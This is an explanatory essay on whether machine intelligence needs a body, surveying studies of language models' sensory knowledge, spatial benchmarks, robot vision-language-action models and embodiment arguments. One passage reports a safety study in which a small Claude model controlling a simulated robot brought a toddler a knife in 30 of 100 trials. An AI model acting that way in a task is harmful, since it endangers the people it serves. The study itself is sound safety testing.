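Psychologists often study what words mean to people by asking them to rate the words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to picture something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head.

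Xu and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. When asked about senses and movements, a model kept answering that it had no body and could not experience anything. The researchers therefore asked how much *human beings* experience each thing, so the test measured the models' knowledge of people.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the words in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with the average human rating was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Because people also disagree with one another, they then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than another person did. In 16 of the 28 comparisons for general qualities (four models on seven qualities),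 they found no sign that the model agreed less. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

A third measure combined several ratings. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. Xu and colleagues treated a word's ratings as coordinates, so the distance between words *x* and *y* is √Σ(*x<sub>k</sub>* − *y<sub>k</sub>*)², where *k* runs over the scales. They checked whether words that are far apart for people are also far apart for a model. For OpenAI's models, the match was slightly worse for the senses than for general qualities, and much worse for actions. Google's models did much worse on both.

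GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The newer models improved most on the qualities that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, which makes sense because people can often see that something is soft or small enough to pick up.

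Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on actions. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, because readers already know that kicking involves a leg, so the models would have had too little data to learn from. Or concepts of movement may depend on having moved, which the models could not do without bodies.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on human ratings of words and then tested it on a separate set of words. Its match with the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also raised its match for *actions* in English from 0.11 to 0.35. The model still had no body, so something else must have caused much of the original gap. Part of the improvement may have come from learning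 how people use a rating scale, since training on similar information in question-and-answer form helped far less.

Newer models do better even without such training. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, compared with the 0.87 expected between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better, but models still did worse on the scales for the senses.

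The same models did far worse when they had to list what an abstract word such as "justice" brought to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The models produced more word associations than people and fewer emotions and inner states. Chlapanis and colleagues compared the mix of answers for each word, and no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would score above 0.9. Larger models were no better. Versions that had only learned to predict text were moderately closer to people, so the later training that turns models into assistants is responsible for some of the gap. The models can evidently provide a good deal of information about feelings and sensations when asked, but they mention them less often unprompted. This difference from people is real, but it would affect few of the tasks on Hendrycks and colleagues'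 list.

### Colours, notes and tastes

On another kind of test, models closely matched some human sensory judgments as early as 2023. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of colours, musical notes or flavours, such as the codes that web designers use for colours, and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. The best model's correlation with human judgments was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute.

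GPT-4's lower score on consonants was as high as anyone could expect, because people agreed with one another at only 0.46. The human data on consonants and pitch were new, so the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4's colour judgments formed the familiar colour wheel, and the models judged notes exactly an octave apart to be especially alike, as Western listeners do.

However, the descriptions themselves may have helped the models. A web colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, and the frequencies of two notes an octave apart are in the ratio 2:1. A model that has read about music and optics can infer a good deal from such numbers without anything like hearing or sight, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when explaining its answers. The models did worst on taste and timbre, where the descriptions were little more than names like "quinine" and "oboe".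 This suggests that text conveys the structure of a sense well when people have already measured and recorded it.

Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit from training on pictures. GPT-4 improved on the older models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour, so they attributed the improvement to its richer training text. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that pictures do help, but both studies compared commercial models that differed in many ways. Training two otherwise identical models, one with pictures and one without, would be a fairer test.

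### Maps inside models

Researchers can also look inside a model for knowledge of the physical world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of almost 40,000 places to Meta's Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text. For each name, they recorded the model's internal activity as a list of several thousand numbers. They fitted a "probe", a formula that estimates latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those numbers. The probe for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in location among places not used to fit it. It accounted for only 36% of the variation among places within New York City, many of them obscure.

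The model might have encoded only which country each place was in, and the probe might have learned where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving out a whole country when they fitted the probe. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

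A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether models use information about the positions of objects described in text, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity that encoded it. Their paper, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, reports evidence that the models use this information.

The most thorough study of this kind began with an apparent failure. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N NW NE". The model chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, the map was a tangle, and the model did much worse when it was forced to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the real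 map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the version trained on random routes and found an accurate map of 4,516 intersections and the streets between them. When they changed the model's internal representation of its position to an intersection beside the destination, it usually continued as if it were there. They also found an internal compass pointing towards the destination. Without this compass, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant places.

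The model made mistakes because the patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. On long, unfamiliar routes, the signal for its current position faded, and sometimes the pattern for a different intersection replaced it. The model then made a turn that was legal at that other intersection but not at its actual position. Strengthening the correct signal prevented many of these mistakes. The model had a good map but lost track of where it was, as people with bodies also do. It learned that map only from records of journeys it never made.

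### People made of dots

When a person is filmed walking in the dark with small lights on their joints, viewers see only a dozen or so moving dots, but almost at once they recognise a person walking. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, tested six models on 228 such clips. In 158 clips one person walked, danced, boxed or mopped a floor, and in the other 70 two people interacted. The models chose among three descriptions, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

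Two human volunteers got about 93% right on the clips of one person. The models averaged between 34% and 40% over all the tasks with these clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on the clips of two people, 50%, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 29%. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reversed the task and asked models to make such animations. Over 90% of the 53 models evaluated could not produce even a basic human figure out of dots.

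Kadambi and colleagues think that people recognise movements shown as dots partly by relating them to their own bodies. People born without arms had trouble with arm movements shown this way, which lends the idea some support. But newborns respond to this kind of motion before they can walk, so natural selection may have prepared people for it.

Another, simpler explanation is that the models received only eight consecutive frames from each clip, each just 128 pixels square, and had probably seen few pictures of this kind in training. Engineers have for years trained ordinary neural networks, which also have no bodies, on recorded joint positions. The best of these networks classify everyday actions correctly more than nine times in ten, although their task is easier because the data specify which joint is which.

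Models have improved somewhat on still pictures. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that Gemini 2.0 could not recognise a simple human figure made of dots. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, though rotating the figure slightly could still make it fail. One model mistook a tilted figure for a constellation. The newest models in either study date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

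### Shelves, flats and ploughs

Models have improved quickly at checking furniture assembly, a task that seems to need physical intuition. In November 2025 the best model identified assembly errors in photographs of IKEA furniture 28% of the time. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra did so about 80% of the time, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), which reports figures from the research group Epoch AI.

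On some tests of spatial reasoning, the best models have caught up with people. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* requires drawing the floor plan of a flat from about twenty photographs of its rooms. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, so neither does especially well. *FlowBench* (2026) tests predictions of how objects would be arranged after an imagined change to a scene. With real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, by the widest margin on questions about whether things were within a certain distance. With simulated scenes, people still did better than every model without special training.

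Other tests from the same month show large gaps between people and models. *TuringSpace* (2026) uses interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. People solved all three versions of a puzzle 84.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 58.4% of the time. Nearly all the leading models did worst on puzzles that involved both space and time. In a Princeton test, the task is to pick which of four photographs shows a different room. People were right 83.3% of the time and the best model 39.7%, and most models did worse than guessing, according to *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026).

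The models have particular trouble judging how far apart things are. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) found that every model it tested was better at working out the relative layout of a scene than its actual dimensions. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 30.3% of the navigation tasks. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered over 90% of questions about height, depth and relative position but only 27% of those about distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, scored 33% on distance and slightly more overall, so this gap may not be narrowing.

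A single photograph often doesn't show how far away an object is, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. People's bodies help them judge distance, because they have two eyes and know roughly how long their steps are. Measurements can also provide a sense of scale. When the Princeton team told models exactly how the cameras had been placed, the models' scores improved markedly, though they still got fewer than half the questions right.

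Some failures seem to involve knowledge of how things work. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about whether the chains in a photograph of horses pulling ploughs are bearing the load. They are taut, so the answer is yes. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that the chains hung slack. This mistake about how the chains looked suggests poor visual perception as much as a lack of experience with pulling, which teaches people how a loaded rope behaves. Elorian chose the example to illustrate its test, so it shows only that such failures occur, not how common they are.

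### What one child saw

Photographs on the internet differ greatly from what a baby sees. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University reported in *Science* on a model that learned from one child's experience instead. The child, Sam, wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned from 61 hours of this video, about 1% of his waking hours, together with transcripts of what people said to him.

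The model had one network for video frames and another for words, and each turned its input into a vector. Training made the vectors for a frame and a remark more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. If Sam's parents often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the word and the sight of a ball would end up with similar vectors.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from Sam's recordings and having it pick the frame that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7%. Vong's model scored only about 35% on photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, whereas a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" easily recognises new balls.

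Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake have since trained models on more of Sam's video, about 200 hours, without any words. At tasks such as recognising objects, their best models did on average about 70% as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Bria Long and colleagues collected 493 hours of video from a group of children. Their models improved with more footage, but remained worse than models trained on carefully selected pictures, especially at vision.

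Like the kittens in the basket, these models received a moving creature's view without controlling the movement. Vong's model still learned to connect words with objects, which is evidence that a learner can get some grounding from passive experience. But the experience was passive only for the model. Sam turned his head towards things that interested him, crawled over to them and picked them up, and his parents talked about what he was doing. His bodily actions had already selected and arranged the data. A camera on a shelf in the same house would have recorded many more hours with no object in the middle of the picture and nobody naming what it showed.

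Video can also teach some basic physics without words. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained a model to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. They then showed it pairs of clips in which one was physically impossible, such as an object passing behind a screen and never reappearing. The model's predictions were usually further off for the impossible clip, much as babies look longer at such events. Even models trained on only a week of video did better than chance.

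### Missing data or missing bodies?

If more recordings or better training can close a gap in a model's abilities, the lack of a body did not cause it. By that standard, the models' errors in rating words seem to come mostly from missing data, since the ratings improved with pictures, larger models and, above all, a few thousand human ratings. The same seems true of much of spatial reasoning. In *TuringSpace*, a small model trained on the puzzles outperformed models more than 250 times its size. Extra training on the Princeton test nearly doubled a model's accuracy in rooms it had never seen. Neither model reached human level, and a model can learn tricks that work only on one test, so these results suggest, but don't prove, that training can close the gap.

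Navigation is a better candidate for a skill that recordings cannot teach. A learner who takes a wrong turn has to recover in unfamiliar surroundings, and recordings of other people's successful journeys contain few such mistakes. The taxi model had this problem, since it lost track of its location mainly in situations that were rare in its training data. But practice at navigating could supply the missing experience, and a simulator might be enough for that, so even this is an argument for interaction more than for a physical body.

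The strongest argument that intelligence needs a body concerns things that cameras and microphones do not pick up, such as effort, balance or the grip needed to hold an egg. Kadambi and colleagues argue that machines need internal bodily states of their own, but for most cognitive tasks a machine may only need to know about these states rather than have them. The wide gap in spontaneous associations that Chlapanis and colleagues found might arise because AI systems have never felt anything, but the later training of chatbots explains part of it.

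An experiment modelled on Held and Hein's carousel could test whether a body helps by supplying more data or by letting the learner control its own movement. Researchers could let one copy of a network control a camera on wheels while an identical copy received exactly the same pictures. If the second copy learned just as well, or caught up when it got more footage, any advantage the first copy had would be due to data. If the second copy stopped improving while the first continued, controlling the movement would provide something that watching does not. A third copy could receive the pictures along with a record of the motor commands and the pressure on the wheels. If it then caught up, the network could learn what it needed from another body's data without having a body of its own.

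## Does acting in the world teach machines what data cannot?

A network that steers a camera on wheels has a body and chooses what to do next. In animals the two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. The kitten in Held and Hein's basket had a body but couldn't control where it went. A program without a body can act and get feedback by editing code, running it and reading the error message. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) blurs this distinction in its title, which stretches the word "embodied" to cover programs that operate a computer. If acting teaches machines something that data can't, software without a body may be able to learn it too.

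### What an experiment can reveal

Suppose a room contains a lamp and a fan with hidden wiring, and you look in at random moments for several months. Both are on in 45% of your visits, both are off in 45%, only the lamp is on in 5%, and only the fan is on in 5%. The lamp might control the fan, the fan might control the lamp, or a hidden timer might control both. Any of the three could produce exactly these percentages, so more visits would not help you tell which is true.

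You can find out by overriding the wiring. You switch the lamp on by hand many times and see how often the fan is on, then switch the fan on by hand many times and see how often the lamp is on.

| Wiring | Fan on when you *find* the lamp on | Fan on when you *turn* the lamp on | Lamp on when you *turn* the fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp controls fan | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Fan controls lamp | 90% | 50% | 90% |
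| Timer controls both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, *do*(lamp on) means that someone turned the lamp on rather than finding it on. P(fan on | lamp on) is 0.9 for all three wirings, but P(fan on | *do*(lamp on)) is 0.9 only if the lamp controls the fan.

The experiment requires control of the switches, but a program connected to them could run it as well as a person with hands. Other people can learn the result without repeating the experiment. Someone who reads "I turned the lamp on a hundred times and found the fan on ninety times" learns as much from the note as its writer did from the experiment. Language models are trained on a huge number of such reports, in scientific papers, repair manuals and forum posts about broken software. They learn from this text passively, but much of it records what happened when somebody intervened.

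### Learning to experiment by imitation

Someone can read about experiments without knowing how to run one. *embodiment is indispensable for agi*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that an AI that learned only from what other agents did could not reason about what would have happened otherwise, or learn to correct its own behaviour. Its example is surfing, where learners must account for their own agility.

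*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by imitating someone else's experiments. In the simplest test, hidden causal links connected five variables, and the links changed in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn, measured what changed, then worked out the best way to raise a particular variable. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions from recordings, without taking any actions itself.

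The recordings included no round in which D affected E, even indirectly. The researchers let the network act in new rounds where E depended most strongly on a chain of causes that included D. The network ran its experiments, detected D's influence and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its actions matched the expert's more consistently than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for sets of five it had never seen together.

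Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had only learned to predict text. In a written puzzle, it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its instructions included four worked examples, but their answers covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could still discover that the third feature determined the reward, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

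These results refute the claim that a learner can't learn how to experiment from other agents' behaviour. They don't show that data can replace experiments, because the network still had to intervene in each new round to find out what caused what. The test worlds were also tiny, and the expert that the network imitated had already chosen good experiments. Lampinen and colleagues warn that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning in people, animals and machines. The point about surfing still partly holds, since recordings of experts, like those of successful journeys, contain few mistakes.

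Developers have since given language models a lot of practice by training them with rewards. This has made the models more useful, but weaker evidence of what passive learning can achieve, because nobody knows how good they would have become without the practice. The practice happens entirely in software, so its success is evidence that acting helps but not that a body is necessary.

### The case for a body

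The best-known case for physical robots comes from Rodney Brooks, who began building them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. His robots ran several simple layers of control at once. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Another, called Herbert, roamed the offices collecting drinks cans. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at its surroundings has less need for a detailed internal description of them, which might be wrong or out of date.

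Brooks also noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings than to add language and reasoning. He inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple to build once a machine could cope with the world. Hans Moravec had made a related observation in 1988, now known as Moravec's paradox, that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts than match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought that walking and seeing feel easy to us because our ancestors' brains had improved at them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent.

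The paradox is partly evidence against the need for a body, although people often cite it to support that need. If computers can do abstract tasks before they can move like a toddler, those tasks don't depend on a toddler's skills, at least in computers. Brooks expected that engineers would have to build abilities in the order they evolved, but they have largely done the reverse. His slogan has held up better, and it applies to software too. A programming agent follows it when it rereads a file before changing it, in case someone else has edited it.

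Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, made a newer case for embodiment in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), published in The Gradient. Multimodal models combine several kinds of data, such as text, images and actions. Spiegel thinks a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, so it needs some kind of body by definition. His other arguments concern what multimodal models understand and how they learn.

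Some researchers think language models build an internal model of the world, and point to a network that learned to track the board in the game Othello from lists of moves. Spiegel replies that people can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. In his view, a language model may reject "the fridge is in the apple" only because it has learned which nouns fit into which phrases, without any grasp of size. That could explain its success with familiar objects, but a rule for each pair of nouns wouldn't help with an object that nobody has written about. The comparison with sweeping is also weaker than it looks, because a system that manipulates symbols can produce the strings of numbers that move a robot's arm.

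Spiegel also objects to training separate networks for text, images and actions and then joining them. He prefers one system for all perception and one for all action, so that shared concepts emerge as the machine interacts with its surroundings. He adds that today's models copy concepts that people took hundreds of thousands of years to refine, without learning how to form such concepts themselves. This version of the inheritance objection is his most serious point. But meeting it would require machines that make discoveries, which software might do by exploring a digital environment.

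Position papers on embodied AI often fail to show that intelligence requires a physical body. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) proposes embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards AGI, in contrast to the static learning of language models. It lists perception, action, memory and learning as the essential components of an embodied agent, but a program that manages a website could have all four. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) calls language models sophisticated "calculators" for words and denies that text alone can test for intelligence. Text may be an inadequate test, but that doesn't show that a machine needs a body to become intelligent.

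### How a robot model works

Robots let researchers measure how much a body adds. Many of the leading ones run on vision-language-action models, which begin as ordinary models trained on text and pictures from the internet. Engineers then train them to predict recorded robot movements, mostly from people operating robots by remote control. At time *t*, such a model receives *o<sub>t</sub>*, which consists of camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and predicts a "chunk" of the next *H* actions, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t+1</sub>*, …, *a<sub>t+H−1</sub>* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*).

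The first such model, RT-2 (2023), represented movements as text, so it could generate them the same way it generated sentences. Most leading models now add a smaller network that produces smoother motion. One example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*). It has about 5 billion adjustable connections, or parameters, of which 4 billion come from an existing Google model trained on text and images. The smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a chunk of 50 movements, which is one second of motion at 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, then the model takes in new observations and predicts a new chunk.

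The instruction can also include a picture of what the cameras should see a few seconds later if all goes well. A separate network, trained on web images and video, generates the picture. It can show how to grip the fridge handle, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify.

Robot data is scarce compared with text or video. Kadam and Parsa report that π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data and LingBot-VLA about 20,000. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours. Most recent robot models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, although *ScaleVLA* (2026) extends the method to 552 billion.

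### How far does body-free training carry over?

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that watching can prepare a machine for acting. They trained a network to predict the missing parts of scenes in over a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second network to predict how a given movement would change a scene, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements.

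To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of hundreds of possible movements and picks the one whose predicted scene is closest to the goal. Both scenes are lists of numbers, and the system measures closeness by adding up the absolute differences between them, Σ|predicted<sub>*i*</sub> − goal<sub>*i*</sub>|. The arm makes the chosen movement, and the system plans again.

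Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. It always reached the right spot. It picked up a cup 65% of the time and a box 25%, and moved a cup to a new place 80% of the time and a box 65%. Octo, a robot model trained on over a million recorded robot movements but no comparable body of video, moved the cup 15% of the time and the box 10%. The two systems also differed in design, so the gap can't be attributed to video alone. V-JEPA 2 needed help from the researchers, who supplied pictures of the intermediate stages and tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. It took 16 seconds to plan each movement.

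General knowledge from the web seems to help robots with some things more than others. Knowing what a colander is helps a robot choose the right object, but may not help it hold the object. Kadam and Parsa report that the developers of π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, trained versions of the model without particular kinds of data. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Data from other robots and places mattered more in unfamiliar homes.

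General chatbots have become surprisingly good at controlling robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which OpenAI's general model Astra beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects. The paper's own experiments show the limits of this ability. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but a model that knows not to give a toddler a knife may still fail to notice that it is doing so.

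In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between answering questions and finishing tasks. Two of the ten general models they tested, Astra and Qwen-Max, each answered about 69% of spatial questions correctly, but Astra completed 80% of the planning tasks and Qwen-Max only 37%. Opus 5.5, the best model at controlling robot arms and grippers, succeeded 47.8% of the time. Models lost their grip on objects, put things in the wrong place or stopped before finishing.

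Practice narrows the gap. Physical Intelligence trained earlier models on their own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, as well as on human demonstrations and corrections. Kadam and Parsa report that this more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest task and roughly halved the failure rate. A later model, π0.7, learned from recordings of these practised models and matched them on the same tasks without practising itself. It did significantly worse when Ai and colleagues left recordings of earlier models' attempts out of its training data. This suggests that a model can learn from another model's practice instead of its own, which is close to what Lampinen and colleagues had found with their five variables.

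Skills can even move between bodies. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. Operators of the small robot had often tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the large arms. This is good evidence that a machine can learn a physical skill from another body's data, although it comes from the company's own tests. Ai and colleagues also admit that their training data is too varied for them to be sure which tasks are new to the model.

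### What robots can do in late 2026

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks that appeared in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Outside researchers' tests generally show worse results, though most use simulated robots, which may fail for reasons that real ones would not.

Many robot models score above 95% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, but small changes can make them fail. Kadam and Parsa describe a test in which π0 and another model, OpenVLA, fell from above 90% to zero when objects were slightly away from their usual positions. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), π0.5 scored 96.4% with reworded instructions but only 26.0% when the task changed. A robot that ignored its instructions and repeated a familiar movement would also do well with new wording and badly with a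 new task, so the first score does not show that π0.5 understands language well. Kadam and Parsa report that many models largely ignore their instructions.

Single movements are much easier for robots than whole chores. The organisers of RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, retested one robot controller on 50 tasks, 30 times each. According to *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), it moved things from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 attempts and opened a drawer in 22, but turned off the stove in only 4. It never succeeded in fetching toasted bread or arranging the tea things. Its overall success rate was 23.6%. Errors add up in longer tasks, so a robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step chore only about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35), unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

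All four robot models in *X2Real* (2026) did worse in unfamiliar simulated conditions, and one fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. The models often completed only part of a task. In the simulated houses of *WorldEdge* (2026), five robot models completed none of the tasks they attempted. A general GPT-6.1 model that planned the work and used ready-made movement skills completed 90 of 149 tasks, but the researchers had tuned those skills in the same houses.

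Robots' dexterity varies widely from task to task. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports how robot-control programs performed, after a round of improvement, on object layouts that the researchers had kept hidden. The programs stacked bowls 86% of the time and folded clothes 59% of the time, but they made toast only 29% of the time, inserted a key 18% of the time and never put away a laptop and headphones.

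Humanoid robots have the added problem of keeping their balance while they use their arms. Kadam and Parsa cite WholeBodyVLA, which controlled a real humanoid through tasks that combined moving around with handling objects. Its developers reported 78% success, compared with 64% for a more traditional system. According to the headline of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), "the real test is doing the laundry". Robots can now do many separate household chores under favourable conditions, but these tests don't suggest that one could look after an unfamiliar home unsupervised.

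### Does a robot's experience improve its reasoning?

Experience with a robot can show that a body improves general intelligence only if it makes the model better at something other than the robot's task, such as judging distances in photographs, checking assembly instructions or solving a mechanics problem. A robot's success at folding shirts doesn't show this.

Robot researchers have barely tested whether acting in the world teaches machines what data cannot. The seven benchmarks that Kadam and Parsa list as the most widely used all measure how well a model handles objects or navigates. The closest to positive evidence is PaLM-E, a 562-billion-parameter model from 2023 that planned tasks for robots. It performed better when trained on a mixture that included web data and several kinds of robot tasks than when trained on separate tasks. This shows that different kinds of training can reinforce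 one another, but not that moving a robot improved the model's reasoning about anything else.

Engineers have worried more that robot training will make a model worse, because attaching a new movement network to a trained vision-language model can damage what the model knows about objects and words. Physical Intelligence therefore blocks the movement network's training signal from altering the rest of the model, a technique it calls knowledge insulation. Many developers also mix questions about web images into the robot training data. Training a network on almost any narrow new task can make it forget old ones, so this damage doesn't show that bodily experience is useless for thinking. But a company that expected robot data to improve its model's general reasoning would have less reason to insulate the model from it.

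Researchers could test whether acting in the world helps by extending the camera-on-wheels experiment. One copy of a model would practise with a robot while another trained on an equal amount of extra video, and both would then answer questions about scenes and machines they had never encountered. If the robot-trained copy did better, researchers would still have to compare it with a copy that had practised only in a simulator before attributing the improvement to the physical body.

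## Must an intelligent system have interests of its own?

A robot that learns to fold shirts is trained to meet a standard someone else chose, while people fold shirts for their own reasons. Some theorists think this difference limits how intelligent a machine can become. They argue that thinking well depends on caring how things turn out, and that only something that can die is able to care.

Having interests can mean having goals, choosing one's goals, or caring about one's own survival. A chess program has the goal of winning, in the sense that it picks moves that make winning more likely, but it did not choose that goal and can't change it. A retired teacher who takes up the cello has chosen a goal, though probably because of things she already wanted, such as music or company. Neither case involves caring about one's own survival, and living things can even pursue goals at the expense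 of survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies, and a hunger striker puts a chosen goal above staying alive. Showing that intelligence needs goals therefore does not show that it needs self-interest.

### Gut feelings in a card game

The best-known scientific case for linking intelligence to a living body comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made bad decisions in everyday life. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis explains this by proposing that when healthy people consider an option, they re-experience some of the bodily feeling that followed similar choices in the past. Bad feelings discourage a choice and good ones encourage it, so people can discard many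 options before reasoning about the rest.

To test the idea, Damasio's group invented the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the payoffs:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
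|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues, reported the most famous result. The team measured players' sweating by how well their skin conducted electricity. Healthy players began to sweat when about to draw from the bad decks, and to prefer the good decks, before they could say which decks were risky. The patients never sweated in anticipation, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

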